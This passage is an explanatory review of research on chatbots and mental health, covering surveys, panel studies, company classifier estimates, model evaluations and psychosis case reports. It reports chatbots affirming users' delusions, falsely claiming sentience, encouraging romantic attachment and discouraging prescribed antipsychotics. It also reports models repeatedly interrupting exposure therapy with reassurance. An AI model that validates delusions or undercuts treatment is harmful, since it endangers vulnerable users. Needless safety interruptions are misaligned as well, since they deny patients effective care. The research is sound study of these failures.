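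Of the 197 German patients who used chatbots and answered the question, 121 had turned to one in a personal crisis, and two-thirds of those said it had not helped. Their ratings of chatbots were otherwise generally positive. Diel and colleagues let patients decide what counted as a crisis, so the answers could cover anything from a bad evening to an emergency. The patients were also all seeking professional care, so the sample would miss people whom a chatbot had helped enough to stay away from a clinic.

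*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% think they do more to help. Adults were also more likely to see harm than benefit in using chatbots for depression (36% to 17%) and stress (29% to 22%). About three in ten were unsure in each case. Adults under 30 were the most negative about using chatbots for loneliness, with 49% expecting harm, although one in five of them say they get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

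People rate their own experience with chatbots more favorably. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) surveyed 496 Americans, and 10% said chatbots had made them less lonely, while 5% said lonelier. Another 45% had noticed no change, and 40% had never talked to one. Among young people who sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 91.7% called it at least somewhat helpful.

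People's survey answers about how chatbots affect others or themselves do not measure those effects. Few people know how chatbots affect strangers, and most could not notice a change in themselves as small as the 0.10 SD that Zhao and colleagues found, or tell what had caused it.

### Why a single survey cannot separate cause from effect

In Hadar Shoval's study, almost half of the generative AI users with severe distress had turned to it for mental health help, compared with nearly a third of all users. As an illustration, imagine 1,000 users, 100 of them severely distressed, where 48 of those 100 and 280 of the other 900 seek help from a chatbot. About 15% of the people who seek help (48 of 328) are then severely distressed, compared with 8% of those who don't (52 of 672). In this example, people who confide in chatbots are nearly twice as likely to be severely distressed, even if chatbots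 have harmed nobody and distress has led people to use them.

The same effect could also hide a benefit. If chatbots had relieved some users' distress, those users could still look worse off than people who never needed help, just as hospital patients are in worse health than people at home even when treatment helps them.

This makes it less surprising that surveys of companion chatbots disagree even on whether users fare better or worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from companions. A large Japanese survey found higher well-being among companion users, especially lonely ones, according to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among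 community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely, particularly if they had few human ties. But among those users, those who felt more dependent on it were lonelier.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. A model that included personality, social network size and problematic use explained about half of the variation in loneliness. Simpler comparisons can mislead because neurotic people with few friends may both use companions more and feel lonelier. But if companions make people lonelier by shrinking their circle of friends, adjusting for the number of friends will remove that effect from the results.

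Findings also depend on who is in the sample. A survey of companion users can compare heavy users with light ones, but not with people who never started, and it misses anyone who tried a companion and stopped. The results from Guangzhou may differ from the American ones because retired people living near few friends have less social contact to lose. They may also differ because the researchers did not draw a random sample and cheerful users were more willing to take part.

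### How a cross-lagged model works

Researchers who question the same people several times can ask which change comes first. The usual tool is the cross-lagged model, a pair of equations. Let L stand for a person's loneliness and U for their chatbot use, with 1 and 2 marking two successive surveys:

L₂ = a × L₁ + b × U₁ + error

U₂ = c × U₁ + d × L₁ + error

The terms a and c measure how much people's loneliness and chatbot use persist from one survey to the next. The cross-lagged terms, b and d, measure how well each predicts the other. If b is positive, then among people who were equally lonely in the first survey, the heavier chatbot users tended to be lonelier in the second. If d is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally in the first survey, the lonelier ones tended to use them more in the second. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other.

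The model can show such a circle where none exists, because one survey answer is an imperfect measure of how lonely a person generally is. Suppose loneliness and chatbot use have no effect on each other, but people who are lonely by temperament also tend to like chatbots. Suppose also that 60% of the variation in each answer reflects a person's lasting level, the rest is passing mood or error, and the lasting levels of loneliness and use correlate at 0.4.

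Loneliness answers then correlate at 0.6 from one survey to the next. Loneliness and use correlate at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whether people answer both questions on the same day or one survey apart. The model's estimates of b and d are both (0.24 − 0.6 × 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.24²), or about 0.10. A researcher would wrongly conclude that chatbots make people lonelier and that loneliness drives people to chatbots.

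With three or more surveys of the same people, researchers can test whether people who use chatbots more than usual later feel lonelier than usual. This controls for lasting differences between people, but not for events that affect both chatbot use and loneliness. For example, a man who retires in March may be chatting more by April but feel isolated only in August, once his former colleagues have stopped calling. Surveys four months apart may also miss an effect that comes and goes within a week.

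### A year of social chatbot use

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Each time, people said how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes and how emotionally isolated they had felt. In each survey, 26% to 30% reported some social use, almost three times Pew's figure for emotional support, probably because social purposes included advice on life decisions as well as company.

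People who felt more isolated tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later, and people who increased their social use tended to report more isolation four months after that. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

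In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a sense of social connection is part of a person's settled self-image, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. This is plausible, but Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question, which is noisier than a longer scale. As the worked example shows, noise in the earlier loneliness score can itself produce a cross-lagged effect. The isolation result, which suggests harm, is therefore more open to this error than the social connection result.

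Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events, including breakups, moves and new relationships, but a list of events cannot capture slower changes such as worsening health or a friendship that weakens over several months. Only 979 people completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

The result nevertheless fits the experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by Fréget and colleagues, in which people were lonelier when they used AI more. A panel cannot rule out confounding, and those experiments lasted only weeks, so each kind of study makes up for some of the other's weaknesses.

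Hedrih reports that the average frequency of social chatbot use in this panel did not change significantly over the year. If isolation and chatbot use each increased the other, both should have risen over time. Either any such cycle was weak, or enough people cut back to offset those caught in it.

### Committed companion users

Folk and Dunn's participants were mostly occasional users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of the 331 who still used chatbots, 217 described the relationship in terms of companionship, up from 173 at the start. The other 108 had stopped using chatbots.

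Zhang and colleagues found that how intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later. The estimate was −0.03 SD of well-being for each SD of intensity, which could easily be chance. They found a further indirect association of −0.03 SD, because intensive users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots intensively at the follow-up felt worse. The total is about −0.06 SD, which is small for people who have built a chatbot into their daily lives.

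Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the link to displacement. At the follow-up, each additional SD of chatbot intensity was associated with 0.17 SD less in-person time with other people, and each additional SD of in-person time was associated with about 0.15 SD higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 0.03 SD, close to the 0.02 they report.

Zhang and colleagues measured in-person time only at the follow-up, in the same survey as later chatbot use and well-being. They adjusted for well-being a year earlier, but a breakup during the year could have reduced someone's time with other people, lowered their mood and led them to use a chatbot, even if the chatbot itself had no effect. The panel is therefore little better than a single survey on the central question of whether chatbot use displaces in-person time.

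Dropout also makes the results less certain. About 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website the team used to recruit them. Those who returned had been less happy at the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but the correction cannot account for differences they did not measure.

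Displacement is also hard to detect because people were already talking to each other less. Pfeifer and Mehl analysed audio recordings of more than 2,000 people in 22 studies and estimate that the average number of words people speak per day fell by 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, the Association for Psychological Science reports. That was before chatbots based on large language models became common. A panel that began today would probably find people talking less each year whether or not AI contributed, so it would need a comparison group of otherwise similar non-users.

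Some chatbot use may lead to more human contact. The same article describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who talked to AI about something unrelated. A panel that records only hours of use would not distinguish this kind of use from time spent with an AI boyfriend.

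### When use becomes hard to control

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) define problematic use as use that people struggle to control and that gets in the way of the rest of their lives. In August 2025 they surveyed 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment the previous summer. In that experiment, some people had used a chatbot daily for emotional and social conversations, while others had carried on as usual.

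People who said in 2024 that they used AI at all for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. But scores were low overall, averaging 1.62, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. The study therefore mostly distinguishes people with no problem from people with a slight one, and provides little evidence about who will become dependent.

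What people used AI for seemed to matter more than how often they used it. Emotional use accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and later problematic use, while frequency accounted for 22%. But Suh and colleagues measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, and the two scales overlap. The first covers using AI to manage feelings, and the second includes turning to it to relieve helplessness or anxiety. This overlap may account for some of the 77%.

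They also measured problematic use only once. Someone who already struggled to stop using the chatbot in 2024 would probably have reported strong social motives then, so those motives may be as much a sign of an existing problem as an early warning of a new one.

Loneliness in 2024 was almost uncorrelated with problematic AI use in 2025 (0.03), but loneliness in 2025 was correlated with it (0.29). If loneliness led people into problematic use, the first correlation should have been larger. But the sample had 114 people, so the true value of that correlation could still be 0.2, and it remains unclear which comes first.

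The follow-up also compared the groups from the original experiment. A year on, the people assigned daily emotional conversations were somewhat lonelier than those who had carried on as usual, a difference in the same direction as Fréget and colleagues found. It was not significant once Suh and colleagues corrected for the other outcomes they had tested, and five weeks of assigned conversations may be too little to matter a year later.

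### AI at work

Gottfried and colleagues found that 38% of employed American adults use chatbots for tasks at work, nearly four times the share of adults who use them for emotional support. AI could affect workers' mental health by taking their jobs, making them fear for their jobs, or changing the work they do.

Germany has some of the best data for studying this, because the German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same households every year for decades. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella used the panel's surveys from 2000 to 2020. They compared the wellbeing of workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after it began to spread through German firms. Braghieri and colleagues used the same method, difference-in-differences, to study Facebook's arrival at colleges.

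Giuntella and colleagues found no sizeable harm to the well-being or mental health of workers exposed to AI. Self-rated health improved slightly, mainly among workers without a university degree, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding. When the researchers measured exposure by workers' own reports instead, they found small declines in life and job satisfaction.

Exposure to AI can be measured by workers' own reports or by their occupation. Workers' reports are closer to their actual use, but mood can bias them, because unhappy workers may notice or resent AI more. Grouping people by occupation avoids this bias but understates the effect of using AI, because many people in exposed occupations had never used it. If a fifth of them had, and it changed those users' mental health by 0.1 SD, the average for the whole group would move by only 0.02 SD.

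The more serious limit is that the data end two years before ChatGPT. At that time, AI in German workplaces was mostly software for specific tasks such as inspecting parts or sorting documents, and few office workers had reason to think that a program could do most of their job. Germany also protects employees from dismissal more strongly than the United States does. The study is good evidence that earlier workplace AI did little damage to mental health in Germany, but weak evidence about the effects of current AI.

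Fear of losing a job could harm a population's mental health more than job loss itself, because it can affect many more people. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs to AI in a year and their symptoms worsen by 0.3 SD, while another 30% come to fear for their jobs and their symptoms worsen by 0.05 SD. The job losses would worsen the workforce's average symptoms by 0.003 SD, and the fear by 0.015 SD, five times as much.

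In Rainie and Anderson's survey of Americans, 64% agreed that AI will undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36% preferred the statement that it will free them to find greater purpose. These are views about the future of society, and people can hold them without feeling worse at work.

To find out whether AI makes workers feel worse, a panel would have to ask the same people every year about their use of AI, their job security and their symptoms. Even then, depressed people tend to be pessimistic about most things, including their jobs, so the insecurity they report may be a symptom as well as a cause. An occupation's exposure to AI is a more useful measure because a worker's low mood cannot change it. Comparing more and less exposed occupations from 2022 onwards, using the German panel or one like it, would test the effect of generative AI more directly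 than asking workers how worried they are.

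## Company chat data and tests of how chatbots respond to distress

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Companies that run chatbots have records of the conversations, and a few have published estimates of how many users seem to be in serious distress. Outside researchers can rarely see those records, so most study how chatbots respond by sending them messages from invented patients or from real people who came to harm.

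### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and cover users active in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, so even tiny percentages represent large numbers of people.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
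|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (includes implicit signs) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the earlier rate of 0.07% still held, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the update gives no new rates.

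OpenAI estimated these figures with classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, and no clinician examined the users to confirm who was ill. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some harmless conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.05% of users without such symptoms, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The announcement gives no error rates, so the true number could be much lower. It could also be higher, because the system will miss ill people whose messages show nothing unusual.

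The rows also can't be added up to nearly three million people, because one person can show both suicidal intent and strong attachment. A weekly share doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis each week, the yearly share could be anywhere from 0.07%, if they are always the same people, to 3.6%, if they are different people every week.

The message shares suggest that many flagged users wrote only briefly about their symptoms. People send ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At that rate, 0.01% of a week's messages is about 1.75 million, or an average of roughly three for each of the 560,000 flagged users. A few users in very long delusional conversations may account for many of these messages.

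Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. That would require comparing users with similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI has no record of what non-users think or feel. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) points out that delusional beliefs are not especially rare in the general population, and that nobody can yet separate cases caused by chatbots from those that merely coincide with their use. The paper adds that Sharma and colleagues (2026) found a comparable rate of severe "reality distortion potential" in conversations with Claude. Similar rates from two companies' systems are mild evidence that the signal is real, but not evidence of what causes it.

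By these estimates, hundreds of thousands of people a week may be discussing psychotic or manic experiences with one company's product, so the quality of its replies matters even if the product causes no illness.

### How much conversation is emotional

Emotional conversations make up a small share of chatbot use. According to a United Nations University summary, Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games or role-play. For *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, classified about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations. They counted a conversation as affective if an emotional or psychological need motivated it, such as a wish for counselling, company or relationship advice. Affective conversations made up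 2.9% of the sample, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

In a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations, about 6% asked for personal advice, and 27% of those concerned health and wellness, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That is about 1.6% of all conversations. The new category included questions about careers and personal finance, so the 6% does not mean that emotional use had doubled since the earlier study.

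At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 1.9% about personal matters comes to nearly 50 million messages. That percentage doesn't show how the messages are spread across users. Every user might devote one message in fifty to personal matters, or one user in fifty might write about nothing else. Phang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found something closer to the second pattern. Most of the users they sampled kept to neutral or practical matters, while a small group of very heavy users often had emotional conversations. If chatbots do harm through intense personal use, the harm will fall mainly on that group, and a company-wide percentage will barely reflect it.

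McCain and colleagues also found that Claude resisted what the user wanted in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, mostly to protect the person's well-being. It's hard to say whether that is too few without knowing how many of the other users needed contradicting, since there is little to object to when, for example, someone wants help preparing for a job interview.

### Replies to single psychotic messages

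In the simplest tests, researchers send a chatbot one worrying message and have someone grade the reply. For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send. They based these on a standard interview for finding people at risk of psychosis and paired each with an ordinary message of similar length. In August 2025 they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT: the free one, the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users. In blind ratings, clinicians scored each reply as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2).

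Every version did much worse on the psychotic messages. The odds of a worse rating were about 43 times as high as for ordinary messages with the free version, 14 times with GPT-4o and 9 times with GPT-5 Auto. These ratios compare odds, so they don't mean that a worse rating was 43, 14 or 9 times as likely. If, for example, 5% of replies to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, the ratios would imply that the same was true of about 70% of replies to psychotic messages with the free version, 43% with GPT-4o and 32% with GPT-5 Auto.

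The confidence intervals are wide (4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto and 6 to 37 for GPT-4o), so the test does not firmly establish that the newer paid model did better than the older one. GPT-5 Auto clearly did better than the free version, which most people use. According to JAMA Network's summary, people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor. If so, the people most at risk were also the most likely to get the worst replies.

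Shen and colleagues tested the models two months before OpenAI's October update. At least two newer versions had appeared by the time the results were published, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Testing with a single message is also artificial, because the people in the press reports had typically been talking to a chatbot for weeks.

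### Replies after a long conversation

Nicholls and colleagues studied how a long conversation history affects a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, while an early version of GPT-5 played along. The researchers then gave this conversation to five models as if each had taken part in it, and added one new message from Lee, such as a question about whether to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. They repeated this with only the first 50 turns, and again with no history.

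Human coders who did not know which model wrote each reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. The average risk score was 1.91 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 1.60 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.51 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.26 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

Conversation history had opposite effects on the two groups of models. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, by which point it was claiming to be conscious. This rise fits the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the history grew, apparently because they used it as evidence that Lee was unwell. A test with one short message would therefore have understated GPT-4o's risk and overstated that of the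 two best models.

Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message, and a single coder scored 135 of the 195 replies. Lee, the one invented man in the study, has only one kind of delusion. Still, the gap between the groups is far too wide for coding errors to explain.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, used a slower script. An invented user who is stressed, isolated and short of sleep sends one message a day for 30 days, and his messages move from odd experiences to psychotic ideas that involve the chatbot. Fifteen models received the same 30 messages, and four trained psychology students rated how far each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

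Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised a problem on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 by day 6, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, never did. Models that recognised a problem did not always act on it. Neither GPT-5.1 model ever suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot, while the three Claude 4.5 models did so on most days.

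Sterna and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 as premature, because the man had reported only mild oddities by then. Many tired, lonely people might write something similar without ever becoming psychotic, so most referrals that early would be false alarms. The test can't show the right day to respond. Each model also had only one conversation, and a second run might have gone differently.

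### Replaying real conversations

Invented patients may not behave like real ones. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) instead draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group, and others had already appeared in the press. The researchers judged that 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking and that the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Such claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. They may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may simply have given them more chances to occur. The 19 people were chosen because they had reported harm, so the percentages describe harmful conversations and can't show how common those conversations are.

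Some of the same researchers then used these records to test newer models (*DelusionEval*; Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). They took 589 conversation excerpts from 18 of the users and gave the models the transcript up to one of the user's messages. Each model wrote the next reply, and another AI model, GPT-5.1, judged whether it showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The judge matched human annotators about 78% of the time, which is good enough to compare models whose scores are far apart but not models separated by a few points.

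In the original conversations, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies showed the delusion-related behaviours, compared with 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. Much of that difference arises because the researchers searched for passages where the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, only 50.3% of its replies showed the behaviours. The fair comparison for GPT-5.4 is with this 50.3%, and its rate is still more than two-thirds lower.

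Progress was uneven, with the older GPT-4 Turbo scoring 32.3%, better than its successor, GPT-4o. Among Claude models, Opus 4.7 was about twice as likely as the smaller Haiku 4.5 to encourage a personal relationship (27.0% against 13.6%). Here too, conversation length mattered. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

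The four tests used different material and different judges, yet for OpenAI's models they all point the same way.

| Test | What the researchers measured | GPT-4o | Newer OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Odds of a worse rating on psychotic messages than on ordinary ones | 14 times | 9 times (GPT-5 Auto) |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Average risk score, from 0 to 3 | 1.51 | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
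| Sterna and colleagues | First day the model treated the messages as a possible mental health problem | Day 22 | Day 7 (GPT-5.1 Instant) |
| Moore and colleagues | Replies showing delusion-related behaviours | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |

Newer models from other companies did not always improve in the same way. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and Nicholls and colleagues found them no safer than a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to its safety, and the harm to a population will depend partly on which company's chatbot people use. The results also show that bad replies are avoidable. One remedy may be fairly simple. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of simulated conversations, reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the chatbot adjusted its replies to a running score of how delusional the user's language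 had become.

### When caution gets in the way of treatment

A chatbot can also fail by being too careful. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 250 simulated moments from prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. The patient repeatedly describes a traumatic memory in detail and learns that the distress is bearable. A therapist who keeps interrupting to soothe the patient undermines the treatment by teaching them to avoid the memory.

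Several of the models did this, telling patients to breathe slowly or notice their feet on the floor, and sometimes suggesting a crisis line. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite once responded to a patient's memory of being taken hostage as though it were happening at that moment. Telling patients "you are safe" was a mistake in this setting, though it is kind in most conversations, and between 34% and 42% of the replies from three of the models contained the phrase.

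Three AI models judged the replies, nearly all of which scored well for acknowledging the patient's distress. Scores for therapeutic appropriateness, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 in routine scenes and from 0.48 to 0.90 in scenes close to a crisis. Scores were lower still in scenes of imminent danger, but there were only six of those, and the paper gives two different scores in them for its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.72 and 0.33).

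The judges' scores differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average appropriateness score of 0.52, while GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90, apparently because it rated them as ordinary supportive conversation. No human clinician checked the scores.

Suhas and colleagues blame safety training, in which developers reward a model for reassuring people and pointing them to help. This is plausible but remains an inference, because they didn't compare a model with and without that training. Their second experiment complicates the explanation. They gave the same models 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, plus 29 in which the patient also mentioned serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm. Two models were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost marks largely because it acknowledged the patient's remark and checked on them at the end. Many human therapists would do the same, so it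 is questionable whether the scoring system should count this as interference.

A reply that suits a frightened person alone at midnight may be wrong for a patient partway through exposure therapy, and a general-purpose assistant often can't tell which one is typing. Ending the conversation also has drawbacks. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that patients whose psychotherapy ends abruptly tend to do worse, and that callers to crisis lines often improve during the call. Nobody has yet shown that the same holds for chatbots, but these findings are a reason to test how a chatbot should withdraw before training it to do so.

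### OpenAI's changes and how it measured them

OpenAI announced its October 2025 estimates alongside changes to ChatGPT. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians to retrain the default model, moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, made crisis lines easier to reach and added reminders to take a break. It estimated that, compared with the August version of GPT-5, replies that fell short of its guidelines were 65% less common in conversations about psychosis, mania, suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common where users seemed emotionally reliant on ChatGPT.

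Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies about psychosis and other severe symptoms, 52% fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer about emotional reliance. These are relative reductions, and the announcement doesn't include the starting rates. If GPT-4o had replied badly in 50 of 100 difficult conversations, a 39% reduction would leave about 30. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures with either model.

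The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. If each had rejected half the replies at random, two would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, so 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Random grading errors usually make two models look more alike than they are, so this kind of disagreement doesn't mean the improvement is an illusion. But it does limit how good any model can be said to be, because the clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies.

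In OpenAI's automated tests, the share of replies that met its guidelines in severe mental health conversations rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the new one. OpenAI wrote those guidelines, built the tests and trained the model to follow the guidelines, so a high score mostly shows that the training worked. Morrin and colleagues add that a fixed set of test questions loses its value once developers start training models on it. The outside tests are more persuasive for this reason, and they support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved.

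OpenAI has since concentrated on risks that build up slowly. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry a serious warning sign from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, they improved by 39% where the warning signs were spread across separate conversations. OpenAI has also introduced parental controls, and in February 2026 it was planning to let adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support.

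None of these tests measured a person's health. Morrin and colleagues argue that a transcript cannot reliably show someone's state of mind, since two people can type nearly the same words when one is calm and the other is close to a breakdown. They want researchers to ask people after a conversation how certain they are of their beliefs and how strongly they want to keep chatting, and then to track their sleep. They would also invite patients to donate transcripts for researchers to link to hospital admissions. Until someone collects such data, it is unclear how much a 65% fall in bad replies reduces harm. The reduction could be large, or very small if most of the people receiving those replies would have been equally ill anyway.

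### Four weeks with Ash

The company behind the therapy chatbot Ash surveyed 1,284 people who started using it between January and June 2026, with a short questionnaire at the start and again after four weeks (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*). Average sleep quality rose from 4.38 to 5.02 out of 10, and life satisfaction from 4.96 to 5.46. People were also more satisfied with their relationships and left home on 5.10 days a week, up from 4.83. The gains were between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations.

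There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may be recovery that would have happened without a chatbot, as it did for people on the Therabot waiting list. Ash users' two sleep scores correlated at about 0.52, which allows a rough estimate of this effect. If people had joined when their sleep was on average 0.5 SD worse than usual for people like them, it would be expected to improve by 0.5 × (1 − 0.52), or 0.24 SD, without any help, which is nearly the whole gain. The season may also have contributed, since many who joined in winter would have answered the second questionnaire when the days were longer.

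The sample also leaves out everyone who stopped using Ash before the fourth week or didn't answer the questionnaire, which probably makes the app look better than it is. The remaining users were more engaged than typical users. Half used the app on at least 19 of the 28 days, and median total use was about 39 hours.

People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more, but use explained only about 1% of the differences in improvement. People who were feeling better could equally have found it easier to keep up a routine. Van Swearingen and colleagues say they cannot attribute the changes to the app. Two of the four researchers work for the company, a third received a stipend from it, and the fourth disclosed funding or payment from several organisations, including the company.

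The study also looked for one possible harm, the inflated self-image that can accompany mania. Participants rated the statement "I have special abilities that others do not", and the average rating did not change. This is mildly reassuring about a general drift towards grandiosity, but rare cases would barely move an average, and anyone who became severely manic might not have answered the second questionnaire.

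The company could run a stronger study at little cost. Like the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, the study could make a randomly chosen half of new users wait for access, then send both halves the same questions, including people who had stopped using the app.

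## Clinical records, case reports and lawsuits

Clinical evidence can link a chatbot conversation to an illness because doctors examine the person, whereas a transcript shows only what the person typed. Most of this evidence so far concerns AI-associated psychosis. It ranges from reports on single patients whose psychiatrists read the chat logs to searches through the clinical notes of hundreds of thousands of people.

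### Two patients and their transcripts

Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman, a medical professional who took medication for depression and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) but had never been psychotic. Short of sleep after working on call, she started using GPT-4o, partly for everyday tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. After another sleepless night with the chatbot, she believed she could talk to him, and hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

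The chat logs show that the woman herself supplied the idea of reaching her dead brother. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She pressed on, gave it more details about him and asked it to use "magical realism energy". It then encouraged her, listing traces he had left online, describing "digital resurrection tools" as an emerging technology and telling her, "You're not crazy."

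Three months later she relapsed. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her ADHD stimulant, she had lost sleep while travelling, and she was using ChatGPT heavily again. Any of these could have brought the delusions back. ChatGPT had also switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". If GPT-5 really was less compliant, her second episode occurred without a highly agreeable chatbot, though one may have made the first episode worse.

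*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He came to a London emergency department after a week of euphoria and racing thoughts, and had slept about five hours in six nights. His symptoms began after he took psilocybin (the drug in "magic mushrooms"), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event. He believed that his brain had been perfected and that someone should study its connection with AI.

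He gave his doctors a transcript that ran from soon after the drug use until he was waiting in the emergency department. GPT-4o offered some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. But when he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight, and treated his question as a sign that he still had insight. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed. He refused the drug and cited the chatbot's advice.

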